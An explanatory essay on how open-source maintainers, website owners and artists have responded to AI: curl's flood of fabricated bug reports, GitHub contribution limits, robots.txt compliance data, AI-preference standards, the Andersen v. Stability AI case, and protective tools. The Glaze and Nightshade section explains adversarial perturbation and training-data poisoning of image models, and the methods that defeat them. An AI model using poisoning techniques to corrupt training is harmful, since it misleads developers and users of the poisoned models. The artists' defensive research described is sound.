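In April 2019, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began paying outsiders for finding security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, described the results in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure* (2026). The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. The share of reports that described real flaws fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025, as people submitted convincing reports that an AI model had made up. Each could take a long time to disprove.

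Stenberg tried milder measures first. According to LWN's account of one of his talks, curl asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning submitters also failed, because they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive.

By April, Stenberg (2026) could report "No more AI slop" in *High-Quality Chaos*. The reports were now good, but they arrived four to five times as fast as in 2024, and he spent most of his days on them. According to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July and felt relieved within days. Stenberg later announced, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), an October release that would fix 22 flaws, one of them severe. Curl's source stayed open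 throughout. The maintainers had ended the bounty because of fake reports, but they paused in July because they were receiving too many worthwhile ones.

Although GitHub sells Copilot, it gave every project on its site similar ways to keep strangers out. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published in February 2026, explains that anyone can now generate a pull request (a proposed change to someone else's project) in seconds, while reviewing one takes as long as ever. The effort of preparing a contribution used to screen out people who didn't care about the project. The terminal program Ghostty had begun moving to an invitation-only model, and its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, was building a system that requires trusted maintainers to vouch for newcomers.

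On February 13, GitHub (2026) let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from established collaborators. In June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and less than two weeks later it let projects stop outsiders from filing bug reports and requests. All of these controls are optional, and GitHub acknowledged in its February post that they may affect well-meaning first-time contributors most.

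A programmer shut out in this way can still read the code, copy it and publish a changed version. But the MIT hackers' drawer worked because the next person could put an improved tool back in it. Under the new settings, outsiders may have nowhere to return their improvements, which makes it harder to reciprocate even for people who want to.

### Closing the source

In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, announced that it would close its source code after five years as open source. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gives security as the only reason. He argues that finding a weakness used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, but now anyone can have a model search public code systematically. He compares open code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault" and cites a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in a BSD operating system. According to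 FOSS Force, he wrote on LinkedIn a day after the announcement that "Open source is dead". The company left hobbyists a separate version, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence.

For its main product, Cal.com had abandoned both access and reuse. It did not claim that AI companies had exploited its code for training.

Discourse (2026), which makes forum software under the GPL, replied that closing the source was the wrong defence, because AI can also probe a running website, and much of the site's code reaches the user's browser anyway. Secrecy would therefore mostly keep out the people who would have helped. Discourse's multi-day scans with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had led to fixes for 50 security issues in a single monthly release. Discourse also suspected that security was a convenient frame for the business pressures on a company with public code, which faces competitors who copy it and investors who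 ask why it gives its product away. In a complaint about reciprocity directed at Cal.com, it argued that a company cannot take five years of community contributions, close its source and call itself grateful.

The code Cal.com left open is consistent with both a security motive and a commercial one. Pumfleet says the company had rewritten the login and data-handling code in its main product, so it could publish the old version without exposing the new one. But *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) notes that Cal.diy lacks team features, automated workflows and single sign-on, which are the features business customers are most likely to pay for. Bleasel also thinks cheap AI-made copies threaten companies like Cal.com the most, because Cal.com's appeal was that it offered an open alternative to an established product.

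The other case that people often cite is much weaker, because the founder of the project called the proposal "more of a joke". In February 2026 a notice on the project page of tldraw, a drawing library, proposed moving its tests to a private repository. Tests are small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly, and a thorough set is nearly a specification. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, explains that an AI agent can use such a set to rebuild a library from scratch. Shortly before the notice, the internet company Cloudflare had used AI to rebuild much of the web framework Next.js in a week. Tldraw's founder, Steve Ruiz, later wrote that hiding the tests would slow his team down and that the value lay in making good product decisions. A companion proposal to translate the source code into Traditional Chinese, so that AI agents would find it harder to copy, also suggested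 that the notice was not serious.

According to Bleasel, the tests never moved. Tldraw was not open source to begin with, since its licence requires companies to pay for commercial use in live products. It does now turn away outside contributions, as it states in its introduction for developers.

### Developers who welcome AI

In 2022, the Software Freedom Conservancy called on developers to abandon GitHub over Copilot. In April 2026, it surprised some of its supporters with *Eternal November*, in which Gingerich (2026) asked free software projects to welcome people who had started programming with AI after the tools improved sharply in November 2025. He compared them to the newcomers who flooded Usenet, an early discussion network, in 1993. Existing Usenet users resented the newcomers, but new customs eventually emerged. Gingerich agreed that most AI slop was "at best, raw material" for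 a contribution. He wanted maintainers to teach newcomers how to turn it into something maintainable, and to accept that some people would rather adapt a program alone and never contribute their changes.

Codeberg's members see the decline of collaboration as a danger to free software, while Gingerich thinks the movement can accept some decline if more people gain control over their own programs.

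Many replies were hostile. miss_rodent welcomed the newcomers but wanted projects to refuse their AI-written code, and proposed changing the definition of free software to exclude the output of any model whose training data and methods are not fully open. Webber, another participant with licensing experience, feared that projects were becoming "potential legal toxic waste dumps" because nobody knows who owns what a model writes. Gingerich told a different critic that people will use AI even if projects ban it, and will hide that they do, which curl's experience with its declaration form supports.

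The Software Freedom Conservancy held public discussions and published its *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026) in June. It later explained that bans alone were no longer a good strategy (Software Freedom Conservancy, 2026). It still supported copyleft as strongly as before, and during the same weeks it was raising money to act against the 3D-printer maker Bambu Lab over violations of the Affero GPL. In November, Gingerich's *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering* (2026) added a practical benefit of AI. Nearly all the people who were breaking into their own devices, which manufacturers had locked, reported using it.

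Stefano Maffulli, a former head of the Open Source Initiative, was far more enthusiastic. In All Things Open's *AI is the final frontier of Copyleft*, he argues that the right to change a program meant little to people who couldn't code or pay a programmer. Now they can tell an agent to make the change. "Claude is more liberating than the GNU GPL," he writes, though he would prefer the coding models themselves to be open source. Bleasel makes a similar point with a story from 1980, when Stallman wanted to modify the software of a new Xerox printer at MIT and couldn't get its source code. Stallman needed only the code, but most people would also have needed his programming skills, which AI can now supply.

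Maffulli's argument depends on measuring success by what an individual user can do with a program. AI has helped enormously by that measure, but a user's new power to rewrite a program does not preserve copyleft's duty to share, which rewrites like chardet's could remove.

### How typical the restrictive projects are

Few people made these decisions. Six council members voted for Gentoo's ban, and SourceHut's staff wrote theirs. Codeberg's vote was broader, but turnout was about 50 percent, and the 358 people who voted in favor were roughly a third of the active members. People who join a non-profit rival to GitHub are also likely to distrust large technology companies already. GitHub, by comparison, had more than 500 million repositories in 2024. Curl's increase in reports was unusual as well. HackerOne, which handled its bounty, found no meaningful increase over the same year in comparable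 programs, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails.

*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found few rules on generative AI in open-source projects. The study covered 14,785 established projects, collected in February 2024 and filtered from about 207,000 GitHub repositories. It searched for mentions of ChatGPT or Copilot in code comments, documentation and the notes that developers attach to changes. In 156 projects, about 1 percent, developers said they had used these tools or discussed how to use them. Only 13 documents contained policies or guidelines, and some projects recommended AI instead of restricting it.

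These numbers understate both AI use and restrictions on it. They leave out developers who didn't disclose their AI use, and the search would have missed any policy that, like Gentoo's, named neither product. The sample also predates Gentoo's ban by two months and modern coding agents by much longer. In 151 projects that disclosed AI use, Xiao and colleagues also found no general rise in code churn, the share of new lines that developers soon rewrite or remove. A widely read industry report had treated rising churn as a sign that AI was damaging code quality, which is one of the reasons projects give for bans.

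More recent evidence suggests that many projects react calmly to AI-written code. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examined 14,300 changes to 7,393 GitHub projects between 2023 and 2025. Developers explicitly credited AI in 29.5 percent of them, and the rate rose from near zero in early 2024 to 40 percent by late 2025. The rate was 80.5 percent for Claude and 9 percent for Copilot. Anthropic's coding tool adds a credit line by default, which may explain part of the gap. Changes that credited AI drew 23 percent more questions and 21 percent more comments, but the tone stayed neutral.

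Kraishan found these changes by searching for the names of AI tools, so the sample leaves out people who did not disclose their AI use because they expected trouble. Those in the sample rarely met with hostility for disclosing it. Projects have also been accepting more work overall. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* reported in 2026 that the number of merged (approved) pull requests had nearly doubled in a year, although that total includes companies' work on their own code.

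Linux, which is far larger than Gentoo or NetBSD, accepts AI-assisted code and makes contributors responsible for having the right to submit it. Webber called this a "handwave", because few contributors can judge whether they have that right. SourceHut considers the policy too liberal for it to host the main Linux project, but it will still host copies of Linux and the work of individual kernel developers, including any AI-assisted code from the rest of the kernel.

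## How websites restrict AI crawlers

Rules about contributions don't stop an AI company from collecting what people have already published. Site owners who wanted to prevent that first turned to robots.txt, a text file that websites have used since 1994 to keep unwanted crawlers away. The file specifies which pages a crawler should fetch, but many of the people now using it object to how the pages are used afterwards.

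### How a crawler reads robots.txt

A well-behaved crawler requests a site's robots.txt file before collecting anything else. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how crawlers should read this file under rules published in 2022 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. If the site has no such file, the crawler may visit any page. If a server error prevents the crawler from getting the file, it should stay away. When it gets the file, the crawler follows the group of rules under its own name or, if there is none, the group marked with an asterisk, which covers every crawler the file doesn't name. Within that group, it obeys the longest rule that matches the page's address.

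*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of a robots.txt file. One group of rules allows Googlebot, Google's search crawler, to read every page. Another disallows every page for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and for ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when needed to answer a ChatGPT user's question. The asterisk group disallows a directory called "secret" for all other crawlers. Googlebot may still read that directory, because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group.

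A site owner can ask GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stop fetching pages by writing `User-agent: GPTBot` in the site's robots.txt file and `Disallow: /` on the next line. The slash stands for the whole site. The rule applies only to GPTBot and doesn't affect pages that OpenAI already has or copies it gets from other sources, such as Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive whose crawler, CCBot, needs a separate rule.

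A crawler can ignore robots.txt. The server sends its pages to whoever requests them, and the crawler supplies its own name, which its operator can change. According to the IETF standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The method also depends on creators knowing about the file and being able to edit it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt.

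### Which crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested whether bots obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy site at their university every two weeks. The first version restricted almost nothing. The next set a 30-second delay between pages, another confined most bots to one directory, and the last banned most of them entirely. Average compliance, weighted by the number of visits, was 62 percent for the delay, 31 percent for the single directory and 26 percent for the ban. Part of that drop occurred because they counted any bot that visited only once as respecting the delay.

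Individual bots differed far more than these averages suggest. Under the total ban, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested only robots.txt. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, does not promise that its bot Bytespider will obey, and 97 percent of Bytespider's requests were for forbidden pages. Apple promises that Applebot will obey, but the bot's compliance was only 4 percent. However, Liu and colleagues found that Applebot obeyed on their test sites. Impostors may explain some of these conflicts, because Kim and colleagues found signs that some scrapers used the names of reputable bots.

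Scrapers that pose as ordinary visitors are harder to study. Robots.txt seems to restrain mainly companies that publicly name their crawlers and have a reputation to protect.

### How many sites block AI crawlers

Site owners could not write a robots.txt rule for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, until OpenAI documented the name in August 2023. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) counted almost 125,000 sites with such a rule that month and 578,000 by November.

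The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited the sources of C4, a filtered portion of Common Crawl that many developers had used for training. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of C4's text fully restricted by robots.txt rose from almost nothing to about 5 percent, and to 28 percent for text from its most critical, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging automated visitors, cites the audit and argues that site owners are using robots.txt, a way to signal preferences, as a licensing system.

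In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million sites that Chrome users visit most for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Of these sites, 10.6 percent fully banned GPTBot, while 4.0 percent fully banned Googlebot. The GPTBot rate was 25.2 percent among the top thousand sites, and by subject it ranged from 4 percent for shopping to over 14 percent for news and entertainment. In a separate sample of 3,668 news outlets, about a third blocked GPTBot. The rate was 55.4 percent among outlets that a media-rating site considered highly factual and 3.7 percent among those it rated low.

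*AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count by the news industry standards body IPTC, also shows heavy blocking by news publishers. Startups appear to block much less. Mehri and colleagues, who sell a service that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, checked the crawler rules of 569 business-software and finance startups on October 7, 2026. Only 18 blocked any training crawler, and three blocked an AI search crawler.

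| Sites | Share blocking GPTBot | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 569 startups, October 2026 | 1.9% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Top million, September 2025 | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top 100,000, September 2025 | 13.4% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top thousand, September 2025 | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 3,668 news outlets, 2025 | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 504 publishers, 2026 | 38.1% | IPTC |

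Companies that sell scraping tools have published conflicting counts of sites that block AI crawlers, so it is hard to tell whether blocking has become more common since 2025. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, Thunderbit (2026) found that 20.3 percent blocked at least one AI crawler, while HasData found 10.3 percent. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7 percent of the sites it sampled block AI crawlers by name and another 27.2 percent exclude all bots, so estimates depend heavily on whether they include general bans.

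### Terms, network blocks, puzzles and tolls

A site can also forbid scraping in its terms of service. Most sites put the terms behind a link at the bottom of the page and treat anyone who keeps browsing as having agreed. Atkinson (2025) explains in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that US courts are reluctant to enforce such terms because a visitor may never have noticed them. He argues that scraping companies don't have this excuse, because a bot that copies a whole site also copies the terms, so the company that sent it has received them. He would exempt non-profits that mainly do scientific research. A court might still care that nobody at the company read the terms. Even if a site wins this argument, its claim faces the same obstacles as the contract claims against Copilot.

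Network providers can block crawlers. Visitors to a site that uses Cloudflare, for example, connect to Cloudflare's computers first. These check the visitor's network address, declared name and browser characteristics, and can return an error, a test to check that the visitor is human, or a maze of fake pages. Over one year, the share of Cloudflare customers' sites that GPTBot reached fell from 35.46 to 28.97 percent, which Cloudflare links to an increase in blocking.

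Liu and colleagues found that blocking by network providers protects sites better than robots.txt does, but incompletely. Google is the hardest case because Googlebot fetches pages for both search and AI. Site owners can refuse AI training by naming Google-Extended in robots.txt, but this only limits how Google may use the pages, because Google-Extended is not a separate crawler. A network provider that blocked Googlebot to prevent training would also remove the site from Google's search results.

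Some volunteer-run sites use Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's browser solve a puzzle before showing the page. The server sends a random string, and the browser tries different numbers until one, combined with the string and put through a hash function, gives a result that starts with several zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so a puzzle that requires four zeros takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average, while the server can check the answer with one. A reader waits briefly and then browses freely, but a crawler that requests millions of pages as a new visitor each time has to solve millions of puzzles.

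Solving Anubis's puzzle still takes little computing power for a company with its own data centres, and a crawler that saves its pass from one page to the next has to solve it only once. Anubis mainly stops crude scrapers that can't run the puzzle, but it can also stop an archive's crawler or a person who has turned off scripts in the browser.

Other site owners want payment. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system in which a crawler that requests a page receives a price and can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Large publishers usually negotiate directly with AI companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that publishers including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while explicitly refusing other crawlers. Automated licensing is still rare among publishers. IPTC found only two whose robots.txt files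 linked to machine-readable licence terms.

### Server costs and beliefs about access

People who run free archives and code hosts can have problems with crawlers even if they don't object to AI training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that crawlers caused 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Bandwidth for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) ask in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* whether such organisations are now subsidising AI development.

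Crawlers put more load on a site's servers per page than readers do. Most readers want the same popular pages, which a site can store ready to send. A crawler that copies everything also requests pages that nobody has opened in months, and the main servers have to produce each one. The load is heavier for code hosts, because they can display every file as it stood after every past change. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 changes could have ten million such pages, nearly all of them duplicates. Codeberg and Wikimedia still supported free access to the material they host. Codeberg complained of this crawling but welcomed downloads, and Wikimedia stressed that its content was free but its infrastructure was not.

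But bandwidth costs cannot explain most of the rules in robots.txt files. In September 2025, 8.9 percent of the top million sites refused Google-Extended. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own, so refusing it saves no bandwidth and only gives a site some control over how Google uses its pages. Sites also began rushing to block GPTBot in August 2023, long before Wikimedia's report. GPTBot made only 0.16 percent of the visits in the server logs that Kim and colleagues collected in early 2025.

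Site owners also distinguish between crawlers by purpose. Among the top million sites, 6.5 percent blocked ChatGPT-User, well below the figure for GPTBot. TechnologyChecker, using a Cloudflare snapshot from September 28, 2026, reports that more rules blocked each training crawler than allowed it. Bots that send visitors back to a site fared better. Some site owners may have copied a list of names from a template without much thought, but the overall pattern suggests that people object to training more than to automated reading.

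Objecting to AI training is weak evidence that someone has changed their views on information freedom. Newspapers, which block AI crawlers the most, never championed it. They let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them readers, and AI answers may weaken that exchange. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, in which people clicked an ordinary result 8 percent of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15 percent when it didn't. Publishers who block GPTBot for this reason are applying the same commercial reasoning they applied to search engines. Nobody could refuse GPTBot by name before August 2023, so some of the first 125,000 sites to block it may have been acting on objections their owners already had.

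### Harm to archives and researchers

Robots.txt is a crude way to object to training because a site can't refuse that use of its pages without refusing access to them. Noroozian and colleagues warn that rules intended for AI companies also block web archives, museums and researchers who collect pages for the public good. The clearest case is Common Crawl, which both researchers and AI developers rely on. Its crawler is blocked by 41.3 percent of IPTC's publishers, more than block any other bot on the list. About 11 percent block crawlers belonging to the Internet Archive, which preserves old versions of web pages.

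The losses may also affect which material remains open. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text. By August 2025, sites had barred Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20 percent of the text collected before 2024. In FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 material to 0.26 percent in the 2025 material. Blocking is a plausible cause, but the comparison can't separate it from other changes in what Common Crawl collected. The researchers expected that educational quality might fall too, but it rose slightly.

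OpenAI can replace some of the data it loses to crawler restrictions by buying licences, but university groups and volunteer projects usually can't. Creators who block crawlers to resist the power of large AI companies may therefore leave those companies with better data than anyone else.

### The proposed standards for AI preferences

Since early 2025, an IETF working group called AI Preferences has been trying to let site owners refuse particular uses of their content without blocking crawlers. In August 2026, its main draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), had two categories of use. "Train-ai" covers using a work to adjust a model that generates content. "Search" covers applications that direct people to the original page with a link, and excludes summaries. A site owner can allow a use, disallow it or leave the preference unknown, and if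 two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. A companion draft puts the preference in robots.txt, so a site could allow crawlers everywhere but refuse AI training by adding the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`.

Such a line would separate the access norm from the reuse norm, which robots.txt has never been able to do. But Keller and Thomson state that recipients can choose whether to follow a preference, and that preferences are not a security mechanism. The law may give preferences some force. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that most of the largest American and European developers have signed a voluntary EU code that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

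The group has missed its deadlines, partly because members cannot agree on how to treat AI systems that read a page to answer a question without training on it. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with a simpler signal. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes a name that stands for a purpose instead of a crawler. A site owner would write this name where "GPTBot" goes now, and one rule would refuse training by every company that honours the signal. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says existing rules for GPTBot will keep working.

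Kelley, who works at Anthropic, submitted the proposal as an individual, so it has no official status. But Cooper thinks adoption by four such large companies could make it the standard in practice. She regrets that it has no matching signal for search, even though Google and Microsoft run almost the entire search market. The companies will not all apply it in the same way. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will also cover "grounding", in which Gemini consults web pages while answering. Microsoft will stop honouring its older opt-outs on March 1, 2027, so sites that rely on them will have to switch.

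A second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for bots to prove their identity cryptographically. That would expose impostors, but sites could also use it to admit only approved or paying crawlers. EFF condemned that prospect in a post republished by Techdirt.

The new signals' effect on archives depends largely on how people interpret them. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), an early version of the vocabulary, listed archives, schools and accessibility tools among those that might have good reason to disregard a preference. The August 2026 draft has no such list, but its definitions of training and search don't cover saving a copy of a page. A site could therefore refuse AI training and still allow the Internet Archive to preserve its pages.

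## Artists and fan communities: from sharing online to demanding consent

Few illustrators can write a robots.txt rule for their own pictures, because they post them on gallery sites that other people run. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all artists, for *Glaze* and found that over 95 percent of the artists put their work online. Most independent artists live on commissions from people who see their work there.

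### Finding their work in the training data

In late August 2022 the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights. A few weeks later *MIT Technology Review* profiled Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy landscapes, in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). According to a site that tracked prompts, users had typed his name about 93,000 times, compared with 2,000 times or fewer for Picasso or Michelangelo. Rutkowski first thought this might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name and found pictures with his name attached that he hadn't made.

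Rutkowski's trouble came partly from the English descriptions he had attached to his pictures. Such descriptions help people who use screen readers, but they also helped the model connect his name and subjects to his style.

Artists could check whether their work was in the training data because LAION, a German non-profit, had published its collection of more than five billion captioned images, LAION-5B. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a searchable database of 12 million of these images that he built with the writer Andy Baio. The Berlin artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst launched Have I Been Trained, a site that covered the whole collection. A photographer who tried it for PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022) found one of his published pictures and then others from the same shoot. OpenAI had not published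 the training images for its generator, DALL-E, so artists had no comparable way to search them. That may be one reason the more open developers drew so much of the early anger.

Getting work removed from training data was harder than checking whether it was there. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband's painting career, asked Stability AI to remove his work and got no reply. The company later agreed to honour requests made through Have I Been Trained. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* reports that these requests soon covered over 80 million artworks, but calls opting out ineffective and says it shifts the developers' costs onto other people. The figure counts artworks, so it doesn't show how many artists objected.

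### The ArtStation protest

ArtStation is a portfolio site where game and film studios look for illustrators. On December 13, 2022, its trending page filled with copies of a protest image against AI art, according to Know Your Meme. Artnet News reported that moderators removed the images and that users posted more, some with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening".

Many of the protesters wanted ArtStation to remove AI pictures. Jon Neimeister, a lead artist on the game *SMITE*, told 80 Level that if such pictures flooded the site, art directors would leave and a new site would replace it. His complaint was about contributions, much like the complaints that led software projects to ban AI-written code. ArtStation refused. Mezha.Media quotes the company as saying it did not want to become "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research and commercialization" where that research respects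 artists' choices and copyright law.

The protesters also objected to AI training. On December 16, ArtStation made a partial concession by announcing a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to opt a picture out of AI use. But PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) noted that ArtStation still allowed training by default and that artists had to tag their pictures one at a time. Someone with ten years of work on the site would have to tag hundreds of pictures, and companies could train on any untagged picture without asking. The artists wanted companies to get permission first.

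### A lobbyist in Washington

The Concept Art Association, a non-profit for people who design the look of films and games, took the demand for consent to Congress. It raised over $200,000, according to Shan and colleagues, and hired a lobbyist. The association's *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies* lists meetings with the offices of Democrats such as Dick Durbin and Republicans such as Lindsey Graham. The association also helped two artists get a hearing at the US Copyright Office.

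The Concept Art Association later reported that it had joined the Copyright Alliance and taken part early in forming the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups. The Copyright Alliance's members include film studios, publishers and record companies, some of which have spent decades trying to stop people from copying their work online. A few have also taken action against fan art.

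The move was less strange for the campaign's leaders than for artists in general. Karla Ortiz, a board member of the association, has designed characters and scenes for Marvel films. She told a Senate committee that AI companies use artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation" (Ortiz, 2023). Artists already expected to be credited, and to be asked before anyone made prints of their work, but many hobbyists had never expected to be paid for what they posted online.

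But studios usually own what they commission. If the law required consent for training on a Marvel design, the studio could sell that consent and the artist might get nothing. Cory Doctorow doubts that stronger copyright will help creators for a similar reason.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 Ortiz, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the painter Kelly McKernan sued Stability AI, the closed image generator Midjourney and the gallery site DeviantArt. They proposed a class action for artists whose work had been used to train AI models. McKernan told Fortune (2023) that "someone's profiting from my work" and described being $200 short on rent.

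Judge William Orrick largely granted Stability AI's motion to dismiss the artists' first complaint in October 2023, but let them amend it, according to Knowing Machines. In August 2024 he allowed the amended copyright claims to go forward. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, explains the two theories he found plausible. The first is that the trained model is an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed form. The second is that a company that distributes the model is also distributing the works. Orrick noted that both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form, which he will consider once there is evidence.

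As with the GPL, the second theory would mainly burden developers who publish open weights, since Midjourney keeps its model on its own servers.

The artists also accuse Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, of misusing their "trade dress" (here, the recognisable look of their work) and of implying that they endorse its product. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), the court postponed deciding whether consumers are likely to be confused.

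By January 2026 there were eight named plaintiffs, including Rutkowski, and they estimated that the class numbered in the millions. They had dropped their claims under the DMCA, and the programmers suing over Copilot later failed with claims under the same statute. The parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) shows how hard it can be to use training data even after a company hands it over. Stability AI had given the artists about 100 terabytes in more than 260,000 pieces, with no index, and said it kept the data that way itself. The artists also had trouble finding a machine-learning expert willing to testify. MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026) reported that in February they added further datasets and proposed classes to the suit. By then Runway, another AI company, was also a defendant.

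The trial was set for September 8, 2026, but did not take place. On September 28, Judge Orrick gave the artists more time, over Stability AI's opposition. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) puts the next major hearing on September 29, 2027, with no trial date. At that hearing, the judge will consider whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of it without a trial.

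### Altering pictures to hinder training

Artists who didn't want to wait for a court could try Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago. It is meant to counter style mimicry, in which someone trains a finished model such as Stable Diffusion a little further on one artist's pictures. Shan and colleagues found that 20 pictures and 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card could be enough. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user did this with the work of the illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away. Programmers had considered this kind of free sharing good manners for sixty years.

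An image generator doesn't handle a picture as a person sees it. A component called a feature extractor first turns the picture into a list of numbers that describe its content and style. Glaze exploits the gap between those numbers and human vision. It makes a copy of the artist's picture in a very different style, say Van Gogh's, and then searches for small changes to the original that give it nearly the same numbers as the copy. In symbols, Glaze looks for a change δ to the picture x that minimises

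‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x′)‖²

where Φ is the feature extractor and x′ is the restyled copy, while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. A person sees almost the original picture. A model that trains on it learns something closer to Van Gogh, and produces that when a user asks for the artist's style.

In Shan and colleagues' tests, 93 percent of artists rated the protection successful. The figure was 87 percent when three quarters of an artist's online work was unprotected, and it stayed above 85 percent against the countermeasures the team tried. The team worked closely with Ortiz and recruited its judges through artists' networks, so many of them probably hoped the protection would work. The choice of countermeasures is a more important limitation than this possible bias, because a mimic can use methods the team didn't test.

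Nightshade, which the same group released in January 2024, is meant to damage new models that companies train on scraped pictures. An artist might post a picture of a dog that the feature extractor encodes as a cat. If enough such pictures enter the training data, the model starts generating cats when people ask for dogs. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) notes that the effect can spread to prompts with related meanings and doesn't need much altered data.

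Later studies found ways around both tools. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig and colleagues (2024) defeated Glaze and similar programs with simple methods that anyone could use, such as running the pictures through image-upscaling software before training. Foerster and colleagues (2025) built a program called LightShed that detected nearly all Nightshade-treated pictures in their tests and could largely remove the changes. Artists are at a disadvantage because the protection on a picture is fixed when they post it, while a mimic can download the picture and wait for a better way to get around the protection.

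Even so, Glaze is good evidence of what its users wanted. Its designers assumed that artists want to keep showing their work to everyone. The tool lets anyone view the images but alters them to try to make AI imitation of the artist's style fail, which a robots.txt rule can't do.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Two surveys give very different impressions of how artists feel about AI. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) analysed answers from 252 practising artists in the United States, a subset of the 459 people in Lovato and colleagues' survey. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals.

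| | 252 practising artists | 378 professional visual artists |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | March to September 2023 | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Recruitment | Social media, flyers, emails to artists' groups and personal contacts, then a commercial survey panel | 35 through convention flyers and trusted artists, 343 through social media after a check of their portfolios |
| Main results | 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, 46% saw them as a positive development, 81% wanted disclosure of training data | 99% disliked generative AI, 85% never used it at work |

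The researchers asked different questions, so their results don't show that approval fell from 46 percent to 1 percent in under three years. Someone can think that AI is good for art as a field and still dislike it, and 55 of the 252 artists agreed both that it was a threat and that it was a positive development.

The two studies also sampled different people. Lovato and colleagues accepted any adult who identified as an artist or worked in a related field, and their 252 participants include photographers, writers and musicians but only six illustrators. Three quarters of Jiang and colleagues' participants made their living mainly from art, and many did commissioned work of the kind an image generator can replace. Jiang, who is also an illustrator, recruited most of the sample through a personal network on sites such as Bluesky and Tumblr. About two thirds identified as LGBTQ+, which suggests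 that the sample reflects a particular community more than the profession as a whole. Participants were not paid, and the invitation mentioned AI's effects on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views.

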